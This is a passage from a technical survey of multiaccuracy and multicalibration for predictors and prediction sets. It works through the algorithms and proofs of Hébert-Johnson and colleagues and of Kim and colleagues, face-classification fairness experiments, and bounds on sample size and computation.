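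Gibbs and colleagues point out that a single shift is the special case in which $\mathcal F$ contains one function. With a larger class, we don't need to know in advance which shift will occur, as long as the class contains it. The guarantee for a single shift is only an average over the new population. At the specialist clinic, weighted calibration could still leave coverage below the target for variable patients and above it for stable patients. When the new population is known and only its overall coverage matters, it is simpler to correct for that one shift.

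### Precursors in econometrics

Economists had already used weight functions to turn conditional statements into averages. In *Inference Based on Conditional Moment Inequalities*, Andrews and Shi (2013) study models whose parameters must satisfy inequalities at every feature value. For example, if a survey records income only in brackets, the average income that a model predicts for people with given features cannot exceed the average upper end of their brackets. Andrews and Shi multiply such inequalities by nonnegative functions of the features, average over the population, and test whether a proposed parameter value satisfies all the resulting inequalities.

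They warn that using a finite selection of weight functions can lose substantial information, since parameter values that violate the original inequalities may satisfy all the averaged ones. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) accepts this loss to handle continuous features. It requires its inequalities to hold only on average over each of finitely many regions, and the loss was limited in its simulations.

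Andrews and Shi avoid losing information by using infinitely many weights, such as the indicators of all cubes in a series of ever finer grids. If an inequality fails on a set of positive probability, it also fails on average over some small enough cube. The number of cubes grows quickly with the number of features. For example, dividing each of five features into ten parts gives 100,000 cubes. Andrews and Shi expect their tests to lose power against some alternatives as features are added.

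They also explain why inequalities need more carefully chosen weights than equations do. Suppose, for example, that a single feature $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 90% prediction sets cover 80% of cases in the lower half and all cases in the upper half. None of the weights $1, x, x^2, x^3, \ldots$ gives the lower half more weight than the upper half, so every weighted coverage is at least 90%. Infinitely many inequalities hold even though half the population has too little coverage. The equation for the weight $x$ fails, because the average of $x$ times the difference between coverage and 0.9 is 0.025 instead of zero. For inequalities, some weights must be concentrated on small regions, so that high coverage elsewhere cannot compensate.

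Research on prediction sets also replaces the conditional statement with weighted averages, but for a different purpose. Andrews and Shi want the averages to retain all the information in the conditional statement. A distribution-free prediction method cannot attain the full statement, so some of that information must be lost, and the choice of $\mathcal F$ determines which.

### Multiaccuracy, multicalibration and other names

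Gibbs and colleagues call this condition "multi-accuracy" and credit the name to computer science research on algorithmic fairness by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018 and Kim and colleagues in 2019. That research concerned predictors such as estimated probabilities. They add that *HappyMap* (2023) proposed the same objective for prediction sets at about the same time as their own paper, although its results assume that the data distribution is known exactly.

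Terminology varies a good deal. Shen and Yu also write "multi-accuracy", and Lee and Ren say that such conditions are "often referred to as multiaccuracy or multi-calibration". Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) prefer "function-class conditional coverage" in *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information*. In *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2025) use "multicalibration" for the requirement that a predictor's error average zero under every weight function in a class, so they describe the prediction sets of Gibbs and colleagues as multicalibrated.

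That last usage is misleading, because the requirement does not even imply ordinary calibration. Suppose a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on half of all days and 10% on the other half, but it rains on 50% of the days in each half. The average error is zero, so the requirement holds for constant weights. Yet the forecasts are badly miscalibrated, which one can see only by looking separately at the days with each forecast.

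*HappyMap* gives a general formula for a weighted average whose weights may depend on both the features and the prediction. If the weights depend on the features alone and the quantity being averaged is the prediction error, the formula reduces to multiaccuracy. Calibration requires weights that depend on the prediction, such as a weight of 1 on days with a 90% forecast and 0 on all others.

Here, multiaccuracy means that the average error is at or near zero under every weight function in a chosen class, where the weights depend only on the features. The term applies to both predicted probabilities and the coverage of prediction sets. Multicalibration also requires the average error to be near zero among members of each group who receive the same prediction. Multivalid coverage, its counterpart for prediction sets, requires the stated coverage rate within each group and at each value of the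 threshold.

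## Multiaccuracy: correct averages over many groups

For predicted probabilities, multiaccuracy requires only that the average prediction in each of many overlapping groups match the frequency of the event in that group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) began with this easier problem in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to introduce their method for calibrating predictions within every group. They called a predictor with this property "accurate in expectation" on each group. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) gave the property its present name in *Multiaccuracy* and used it to repair existing classifiers.

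### Which groups to protect

Both papers are about fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage. Members of one community are poorer on average and repay less often. An algorithm tuned for profit may distinguish carefully among other applicants but give everyone in this community the same low probability. The average prediction for the community is right, but the lender refuses the community's creditworthy members.

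Adding "creditworthy members of this community" to the list of groups would fix this problem. But nobody can list every group that might matter, and accuracy on every possible set of people would require the true probability for each person. As a compromise, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask for accuracy on every group that can be identified by a simple computation, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. To justify this, they imagine an auditor who finds afterwards that a group did better than predicted. Either the learning algorithm overlooked the group's potential or the group's members were lucky. It is unreasonable to blame the algorithm if no feasible computation on the data could have picked out the group beforehand.

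The list of groups can be long. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 groups defined by the values of exactly four. The groups overlap, and many have nothing to do with race or sex.

The guarantee covers only errors that arise in learning from the data. If the available attributes cannot distinguish the creditworthy members of the community from the rest, no group on the list will isolate them. If past discrimination has lowered the community's incomes and made its members less likely to repay, an accurate predictor will reflect their lower repayment rate.

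### Two definitions

Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of the event for a case with features $x$. In the first definition, a predictor $f$ is multiaccurate with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)-p^*(X)\mid X\in G\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every group } G \text{ on the list.}$$

Nobody observes $p^*$, but its average over a group is the frequency of the event there, which labelled cases can estimate.

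Kim and colleagues replace the list of groups with a class $\mathcal G$ of weight functions $g$ that take values between $-1$ and 1. Their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,(f(X)-Y)\big]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G .$$

This inequality has no absolute value, so the indicator of a group rules out only predictions that are too high on average. To rule out predictions that are too low on average, the class must also contain the negative of the indicator.

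The tolerances also differ. The first definition limits a group's average error to $\varepsilon$. The second allows a group with share $\gamma$ an average error of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma$, as the tolerance for coverage does.

The second condition predates its use in fairness. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* that a simple function $f$ can replace an arbitrarily complicated function $p^*$ without any test in a given class detecting the substitution, in the sense that $p^* - f$ is nearly uncorrelated with every test. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that this is equivalent to multiaccuracy.

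Trevisan and colleagues also explain that the simple function can satisfy the condition and still be wrong on many inputs. Roughly speaking, the tests cannot distinguish the inputs where it is too high from those where it is too low.

### The algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit their algorithm to Trevisan and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Predict 1/2 for everybody.
2. For each group on the list, compare the average prediction with the frequency of the event.
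3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the prediction of every member of the group. Move any prediction that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end.
4. Repeat until no group needs a correction.

Suppose the population consists of four equally large cells with true probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The list contains three groups: everyone, cells 3 and 4, and cells 2 and 4. The event happens to 55% of everyone, 80% of the second group and 70% of the third. With exact frequencies and a very small tolerance, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

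| Correction | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Mean squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0900 |
| Everyone, +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0875 |
| Cells 3 and 4, +0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0563 |
| Cells 2 and 4, +0.025 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.80 | 0.825 | 0.0559 |
| Everyone, −0.1375 | 0.4125 | 0.4375 | 0.6625 | 0.6875 | 0.0370 |
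| Limit after many corrections | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |

Correcting the average for one group can make it wrong for another. The first correction makes the average for everyone right, but the second raises it to 0.675, which is too high. It is not obvious that this process ever ends, but the last column falls at every step.

The proof shows that it always does. Let $\delta$ be the average of $p^*-f$ in a group $G$ that needs a correction, so $|\delta|>\varepsilon$. Adding $\delta$ to every member's prediction lowers the mean squared distance by

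$$\mathbb P(X\in G)\,\big(2\delta\cdot\delta-\delta^2\big)=\mathbb P(X\in G)\,\delta^2>\gamma\varepsilon^2 ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Moving a prediction back into the range from 0 to 1 only brings it closer to the true probability. The starting prediction of 1/2 is never more than 1/2 away from the truth, so the mean squared distance begins at no more than 1/4. It cannot fall below zero, and the algorithm therefore stops after at most

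$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow for estimated frequencies, with errors of up to a quarter of the tolerance when measured in the smallest group. Each correction then still gains at least $\tfrac{3}{16}\varepsilon^2\gamma$, so the order of the bound is the same.

The number of groups does not appear in the bound. If the 20 attributes are independent and each applies to half the population, each of the 77,520 groups contains 1/16 of it, and a tolerance of 0.05 requires at most 1,600 corrections. The resulting predictor is a starting value followed by a list of corrections, so it is fairly simple to store and evaluate. The search is the slow part, since each pass may have to check every group.

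The same argument works if the algorithm starts from an existing model instead of 1/2. Every correction lowers the average squared error, so by that measure there is no trade-off between this kind of fairness and overall accuracy. But the prediction for a particular cell can get worse. In the example, the first correction moved the prediction for cell 1 from 0.5 to 0.55, although the true probability is 0.2.

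### Why the averages can be right and every prediction wrong

The limiting predictions of 0.15, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.95 match all three group averages exactly, but each prediction is off by 0.05. The predictions are too low in cells 1 and 4 and too high in cells 2 and 3. Every group on the list contains equal numbers of people from both kinds of cell, so the errors cancel. Trevisan and colleagues describe this situation, in which no test can distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

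Larger errors could also go unnoticed. The predictions 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 have the same three averages but are wrong by 0.2 in every cell. Three averages cannot determine four probabilities. Adding cell 4 as a group of its own would fix this, because only the true probabilities satisfy all four conditions. Real populations have far more kinds of case than anyone can list and estimate, so group averages never fully determine the probabilities.

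The limiting predictions also have a simple form. They equal 0.15, plus 0.5 for members of cells 3 and 4, plus 0.3 for members of cells 2 and 4. This is exactly what a least-squares regression of the outcome on the group indicators would produce. As Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, note, minimising squared loss over a class of functions yields multiaccuracy for that class, and so does fitting a generalized linear model such as logistic regression. For least squares, the reason is that adding a small multiple $t$ of a weight function $g$ to the predictions changes the mean squared error at the rate

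$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb E\big[(Y-f(X)-t\,g(X))^2\big]\Big|_{t=0}=-2\,\mathbb E\big[g(X)(Y-f(X))\big].$$

At the minimum this rate is zero, so the error is uncorrelated with $g$.

Many analysts have therefore long been fitting multiaccurate predictors without calling them that. For a few dozen groups, a regression with an indicator for each is probably the easiest method. With tens of thousands, an unrestricted regression can fit noise in the training outcomes, so it makes more sense to correct only the groups whose averages are clearly off.

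### How much data it takes

The algorithm uses outcomes only to estimate the frequency of the event in each group. Average predictions require features but no outcomes, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that features are cheap to obtain. Since the list of groups never changes, one labelled sample can serve for all the corrections. The number of labelled cases needed is of order

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\varepsilon^2\gamma},$$

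leaving aside smaller logarithmic factors and the dependence on the permitted chance of failure.

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ in this expression is about the number of cases needed to estimate a frequency to within $\varepsilon$. Only a fraction $\gamma$ of the sample belongs to the smallest group, so the whole sample has to be $1/\gamma$ times as large. The logarithm comes from needing all the estimates to be accurate at the same time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average of $m$ outcomes is off by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. This bound falls exponentially with $m$, so a modest increase in the sample is enough to keep all the estimates accurate even when there are many groups.

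For the 77,520 groups above, estimating every frequency to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability takes about 3,000 cases per group, or 48,000 altogether. With 40 attributes instead of 20, there are 1,462,240 groups, almost 19 times as many, but the total number of cases needed rises only to about 57,000.

No method can avoid this dependence in general. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) show in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that in the worst case any algorithm needs a sample of order $\log(\text{number of tests})/\varepsilon^2$, with $\varepsilon$ as in the second definition, even if it randomises its predictions. They adapt the bound from work by Gibbs and Tibshirani. Conditioning on the predicted value as well requires a larger sample, about $1/\varepsilon^3$ according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026).

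### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim and colleagues consider a user who has bought access to a classifier's predictions but cannot inspect or retrain the classifier. The user also has a small labelled sample from the population of interest. The paper's algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, uses the predictions and the sample to correct the classifier's output.

Instead of a list of groups, it relies on an auditor, which is an ordinary learning algorithm such as ridge regression or a shallow decision tree. The auditor tries to predict the classifier's errors from the features. Each round has three parts:

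1. Run the auditor on the whole population, on the cases whose original prediction was above 1/2, and on the remaining cases. Each run produces a function $h(x)$ between $-1$ and 1 that should be high where the current predictions are too high.
2. Choose the run whose $h$ has the largest average product with the error $f-y$. Stop if that average is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Otherwise, multiply the odds of each prediction in that part of the population by $e^{-\eta h(x)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

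A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. With $h(x)=1$ and $\eta=0.5$, the odds fall to 2.43 to 1, and the new prediction is 0.71. Unlike the additive corrections above, these updates always keep predictions between 0 and 1.

The proof of termination follows the same plan as before, but replaces squared distance with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. With a step size of $\varepsilon/4$, every round lowers the average loss by at least $\varepsilon^2/16$. If the initial loss is $L$, there can be at most $16L/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so a classifier that starts out accurate needs fewer of them.

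A user would also want to know that the correction will not damage groups the classifier already handles well. Kim and colleagues prove what they call a do-no-harm guarantee. Suppose a group has a share of at least $\gamma$, the auditor checks its indicator and the negative of it, and the tolerance is at most $\beta\gamma$ for some chosen $\beta$. Then

$$\text{new error rate}\ \le\ 3\times\text{old error rate}+4\beta .$$

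The split by original prediction makes this possible. If the classifier was nearly always right about the members it labelled positive, almost all of them have $y=1$, so multiaccuracy keeps their average prediction close to 1. A correct positive label flips only if the prediction for that case drops to 1/2 or less, so only a few can flip before the average is too low.

The bound is weaker than its name suggests. With $\beta=0.01$, it allows a group's error rate to rise from 1% to 7%. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and do not expect error rates to rise in practice.

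A classifier with a low average error can still get many labels wrong. Kim and colleagues show that if some function in the class matches the correct labels on a group (coded as $\pm1$, and as 0 outside the group) up to an average discrepancy of $\tau$ over the population, the classifier's error rate on that group is at most $2(\varepsilon+\tau)/\gamma$. For a group that makes up 20% of the population ($\gamma=0.2$), with $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $\tau=0.01$, this bound is 15%. The result is useful only if the class contains a good classifier for the group.

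### The 2018 experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that classified faces as male or female. They had trained it on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and its accuracy on other photographs from that collection was 98.4%. They then corrected it with two other datasets, LFW+a and PPB. Only 21% of the faces in LFW+a are female. The Gender Shades study of commercial face classifiers had assembled PPB to balance sex and skin colour. The auditor received a compressed version of each image but no information about race or skin colour. For comparison, Kim and colleagues also retrained the network's last two layers on the same data, a method that requires access to the network's internals.

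| Error rate (%) | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| PPB, darker-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| PPB, lighter-skinned women | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPB, men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The error rate for women on LFW+a fell by half, but the rate for men more than quadrupled. Per 1,000 images, that is about 25 fewer errors on women and 20 more on men. Kim and colleagues report that the overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but their figures for women and men imply about 4.9%. The do-no-harm theorem does not strictly apply here, because nobody had specified men as a group for the auditor to check. Still, the result shows that a well-served group can be harmed.

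The PPB result is more impressive because the correction used only 855 images and took five rounds. But the test set was small, with about 88 darker-skinned women. The classifier's errors on them fell from roughly 35 to 11, compared with 6 after retraining. When Kim and colleagues reduced the number of images further, Multiaccuracy Boost did better than retraining.

In the first round on PPB, the auditor gave its highest scores to images of women with various skin colours and its lowest to images of men in suits. In the second round, the highest-scoring images were all of darker-skinned women. An auditor can therefore help developers find a problem they had not thought to look for.

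Results improved in every group in two tests on tabular data. The overall error rate in predicting whether people earn more than \$50,000 a year fell from 19.3% to 14.7%. In a disease-prediction task with real patients and artificial outcomes, the error rate for older women fell from 36.8% to 26.5%. In both tests, training a separate network for each group on the same small sample did worse.

These experiments all measured classification errors, so they provide evidence that auditing finds correctable mistakes but don't directly test multiaccuracy. Their results also depend on the auditor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier will pass the audit if its mistakes follow a pattern too complicated for the auditor to learn.

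### The main objection

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues raise the most serious objection to multiaccuracy right after defining it. Suppose every member of a group has a true probability of 1/2. A predictor that assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half is accurate in expectation, just as the miscalibrated rain forecasts of 90% and 10% had an average error of zero. Yet a lender who relied on it would approve one half of the group and reject the other, even though everyone in the group has the same true probability.

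A longer list of groups helps only if some group contains noticeably more of one class than the other. This is unlikely if the predictor assigns each person a zero or one by coin toss. If each of the 77,520 groups has at least 10,000 members, there is a more than 99% chance that the average prediction in every group is within 3 percentage points of 1/2.

The algorithm that starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone would never produce such a predictor, because it would find nothing to correct. The objection matters more when someone applies multiaccuracy to an existing model. If that model already makes arbitrary distinctions of this kind, the algorithm will keep them because the group averages are correct.

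The weakness goes beyond artificial cases where nothing is predictable. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that a multiaccurate predictor can be useless for guessing outcomes even when one of the weight functions would do fairly well on its own. A small example shows how this can happen. A hospital has two groups of 400 patients, and the event happens to 300 patients in group A and 100 in group B. Guessing from the group alone is right 75% of the time. Now consider a predictor that gives these results:

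| | Predicted 1 | Event occurs | Predicted 0 | Event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Group B | 100 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

The average prediction matches the event rate in each group, 75% in group A and 25% in group B. But the event happens to half of the patients with a prediction of 1 and half of those with a prediction of 0, so the prediction alone gives no information about the outcome.

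Rounding an exactly multiaccurate predictor to 0 or 1 can give up to twice the error rate of the best yes-or-no rule in the class. If the class contains a rule that is right 90% of the time, the rounded predictor is therefore right at least 80% of the time. Casacuberta and colleagues show that the guarantee disappears when the best rule is right only 75% of the time, because doubling its 25% error rate gives 50%, which is no better than guessing.

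They still see a case for multiaccuracy because it is easy to achieve and standard regression methods already provide it. It is also sufficient when only totals matter. For example, a hospital can add up multiaccurate predictions to estimate how many patients in each group will need a bed, even if it could not rely on them to decide who gets one. For decisions about people with a particular prediction, the averages must also be right among the people who receive that prediction. Both of the predictors above would fail this test.

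## Multicalibration: correct averages at each predicted value

Multicalibration compares predictions with outcomes among the members of each group who share a prediction. This rules out some predictors that multiaccuracy allows, such as those that give some people a 1 and others a 0 even though all of them have the same true probability.

### Calibration on a group

In the simplest version, a predictor $f$ is calibrated on a group $G$ with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

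$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^*(X)-v\mid X\in G,\ f(X)=v\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every value } v \text{ that } f \text{ takes in } G,$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability. The predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on every group on the list.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add two allowances to make this achievable. The first exempts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group, because some predicted values may apply to too few of its members to estimate, from a sample of reasonable size, how often the event happens to them. The second is rounding, because if a predictor gave every person a different number, there would be nothing to average at each value. The algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width $\lambda$, treats predictions in the same bin as equal, and replaces them at the end with their average. This moves a prediction by at most $\lambda$, so the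 tolerance grows to at most $\varepsilon+\lambda$.

With $\varepsilon=\lambda=0.1$, there are ten bins. The algorithm can ignore any bin that holds less than 1% of a group, because all such bins together hold less than 10% of the group.

In the four-cell example, the predictions 0.15, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.95 were multiaccurate because they had the right average in all three groups, although the true probabilities were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. They are not multicalibrated. Each cell has its own predicted value, so checking the average at each value reveals the error of 0.05 in every cell.

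Multicalibration is also stronger than ordinary calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and the rest are certain not to. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. But if the people certain to have the outcome are a listed group, this predictor is not multicalibrated, because everyone in that group has the outcome and the predictor gives them a probability of 1/2.

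Multiaccuracy would catch that failure too. But a predictor can be both multiaccurate and calibrated overall without being multicalibrated. Suppose a hospital has two clinics with 200 patients each, and the event happens to these numbers of patients:

| | Predicted 0.4 | Predicted 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North clinic | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| South clinic | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
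| Total | 80 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration, and the average prediction of 0.5 is right for each clinic. Yet all four predictions are off by 0.1. At the north clinic, patients with a predicted risk of 60% are no more likely to have the event than those with a predicted risk of 40%. At the south clinic, the difference in risk between these two groups is larger than predicted.

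### Correcting people who share a prediction

The algorithm resembles the one for multiaccuracy, but it corrects only part of a group at a time:

1. Predict 1/2 for everybody.
2. For each group and each bin, find the members whose current prediction falls in that bin. Skip them if they make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon\lambda$ of the group.
3. Compare their average prediction with the frequency of the event among them. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to these members' predictions, and move any prediction that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end.
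4. Repeat until nobody needs a correction. Then give everyone in the same bin that bin's average prediction.

The results below are for the four-cell example, with exact frequencies, very narrow bins and the same three groups as before (everyone, cells 3 and 4, and cells 2 and 4).

| Correction | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Mean squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0900 |
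| Everyone at 0.5, +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0875 |
| Cells 3 and 4, those at 0.55, +0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0563 |
| Cells 2 and 4, those at 0.55, −0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0506 |
| Cells 2 and 4, those at 0.80, +0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.0406 |
| Everyone at 0.55, −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| Everyone at 0.80, −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |

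The first two corrections are the same as for multiaccuracy. After them, cells 2 and 4 have different predictions, so the algorithm treats them separately even though the list contains them only as a pair. Six corrections recover the true probabilities exactly here because the three groups are enough to tell all four cells apart. But in a real population, many people with different probabilities belong to exactly the same groups, and the algorithm can stop while still giving them the same prediction.

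Each correction applies to at least a fraction $\varepsilon\lambda\gamma$ of the population and shifts their predictions by more than $\varepsilon$, so with exact frequencies it lowers the mean squared distance from the truth by more than $\varepsilon^3\lambda\gamma$. That distance starts at no more than 1/4, which limits the number of corrections to

$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^3\lambda\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon=\lambda=\gamma=0.1$ this is 25,000, compared with 250 for multiaccuracy. The final predictor is again a list of corrections whose length does not depend on the number of groups, but each correction now applies only to group members whose current prediction falls in a particular bin.

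### Reusing the same sample

For multiaccuracy, one labelled sample could be used for every correction because the list of frequencies to estimate never changed. For multicalibration, the sets of people depend on the current predictions, which depend on frequencies estimated earlier from the same sample. Suppose the event is, by chance, unusually common among some of the sampled patients. The algorithm raises the predictions for patients like them, and may next estimate the frequency among exactly the patients whose predictions it just raised. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover this second estimate, because it requires a set fixed before looking at the data and the data helped to select this one.

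Drawing a fresh sample for every correction would solve the problem but require much more data, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use differential privacy instead. A randomised procedure is differentially private if replacing any one record in its data hardly changes the probability of any output. The property was originally meant to protect people whose records are in a database. If the estimated frequencies have this property, they reveal very little about the chance features of the sample. The sets the algorithm selects using them are then nearly independent of those features, so the frequencies within these sets stay close to those in the population.

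Privacy requires adding random noise, and the noise must grow with the amount of information released. The algorithm therefore passes its current average prediction for a set to a private procedure, which normally returns only that the prediction is close enough and releases a noisy estimate only when the prediction is clearly off. The number of checks grows with the number of groups, but the number of estimates released does not.

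The resulting sample size is of order

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\varepsilon^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}.$$

The table compares this with the alternatives, with $\lambda=\varepsilon$ and leaving aside constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of the sample size | With $\varepsilon=\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma)$ | 1,000 |
| Multicalibration, if the sets were known in advance | $1/(\varepsilon^4\gamma)$ | 100,000 |
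| Multicalibration with differential privacy | $1/(\varepsilon^{5.5}\gamma^{1.5})$ | 10 million |
| Multicalibration with a fresh sample for each correction | $1/(\varepsilon^8\gamma^2)$ | 10 billion |

By this calculation, multicalibration needs 10,000 times as many labelled cases as multiaccuracy. However, these figures are the amounts of data that the proofs guarantee to be enough for particular algorithms, and later work has shown that much less is sufficient.

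### The best possible sample size

Different papers measure miscalibration differently, which long made their results hard to compare. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts them to a common measure, and requires

$$\max_{G}\ \sum_v\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{X\in G,\ f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon .$$

This is the expected calibration error within a group, multiplied by the group's share of the population. Small groups can therefore have larger calibration errors than the original definition allows, and $\gamma$ no longer appears in the sample size. Under this measure, the original algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ cases. Later methods reduced this to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and then $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The paper proves that $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors, provided the number of groups can grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The same exponent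 holds for predicting quantiles of an outcome with bounded density.

Overall calibration alone takes only $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, because predicting the average for everyone is enough. Multicalibration also takes $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases when the number of groups is fixed. With $k$ groups, there are at most $2^k$ combinations of memberships, and predicting the event's frequency in each combination achieves multicalibration. But this method multiplies the number of cases needed by up to $2^k$, which exceeds a million for 20 groups.

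The exponent 3 comes from a hard example with $m\approx 1/\varepsilon$ equally common kinds of case, whose true probabilities increase in steps of about $1/m$. The proof constructs a short list of groups on which only predictors close to the true probabilities can be multicalibrated. Estimating the probability for one kind to within about $1/m$ takes about $m^2$ cases of that kind, and there are $m$ kinds, so the total is about $m^3\approx 1/\varepsilon^3$.

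A matching calculation shows why about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases are enough. Rounding predictions to $K$ values adds an error of up to about $1/K$, and estimating $K$ frequencies from $n$ cases adds about $\sqrt{K/n}$. The two are equal when $K=n^{1/3}$, which gives a total error of order $n^{-1/3}$, or order $\varepsilon$ when $n=\varepsilon^{-3}$.

Lu and colleagues give the current rate with the number of groups included:

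$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

For a million groups and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first term is about 138,000 and the second is 1,000,000. Even a very long list of groups therefore adds little to what conditioning on the predicted value already requires.

The first methods to reach the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate produced randomised predictors, so two patients with identical features could receive different risk scores, which would be hard to defend in a hospital. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) achieves the same rate with a predictor that always gives the same score for the same features.

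Multicalibration is also possible online, where a forecaster makes one prediction after another and an adversary may choose the outcomes. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error over $T$ rounds must grow like $T^{2/3}$, which matches the best algorithms up to logarithmic factors. An example with a million rounds shows where this rate comes from. Suppose a forecaster knows each true probability but rounds it to one of 100 values. Rounding adds an error of up to about 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total. If the forecaster uses each value 10,000 times, chance shifts the sum of the outcomes for each value by about 100, which adds another 10,000 across all 100 values. Using more values would reduce the rounding error but increase the noise.

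For overall calibration, a forecaster can do slightly better than this by deliberately predicting something other than the true probability to cancel earlier errors. The lower bound for multicalibration removes this advantage with three groups of rounds: those where the prediction is well above the true probability, well below it, or close to it. Predictions far from the true probability accumulate errors in one of the first two groups, and predictions close to it accumulate noise in the third. These groups depend on the forecast. If groups may depend only on the features, the proof needs a number of groups that grows slowly with $T$. With a fixed number of such groups, multicalibration is at most a constant factor harder than calibration, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of group memberships.

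### The cost of searching for a group

The number of groups hardly affects how much data is needed, but it greatly affects computing time. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues checks every group in turn, which is feasible for 77,520 groups but not for all decision trees of moderate depth. A faster method would have to find a miscalibrated group without checking each one.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. If some rule in a class predicts a yes-or-no label noticeably better than chance, even if no rule predicts it well, a weak agnostic learner must find a rule, inside or outside the class, that also beats chance by a certain margin.

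Such a learner makes multicalibration possible because we can run it on the people in one bin, using each person's prediction error $f-y$ as the label. If a group is miscalibrated in that bin, membership in the group is correlated with the labels, so the learner must return some function that is also correlated with them. Subtracting a small multiple of this function from the predictions moves them closer to the truth, even if the function doesn't correspond to any listed group.

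The reverse also holds. Suppose labels are correlated with membership in an unknown group. A multicalibrated predictor's average in that group has to be right, so it falls on the same side of one half as the average label. Because the predictor is also calibrated, rounding any prediction other than one half gives the correct label more often than not. The rounded predictions therefore beat chance.

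Agnostic learning is hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the equivalence implies that the running time of any general algorithm for multicalibration grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. In practice, developers can use an ordinary learning algorithm for the search, as Multiaccuracy Boost does, but it is not guaranteed to find every miscalibrated group.

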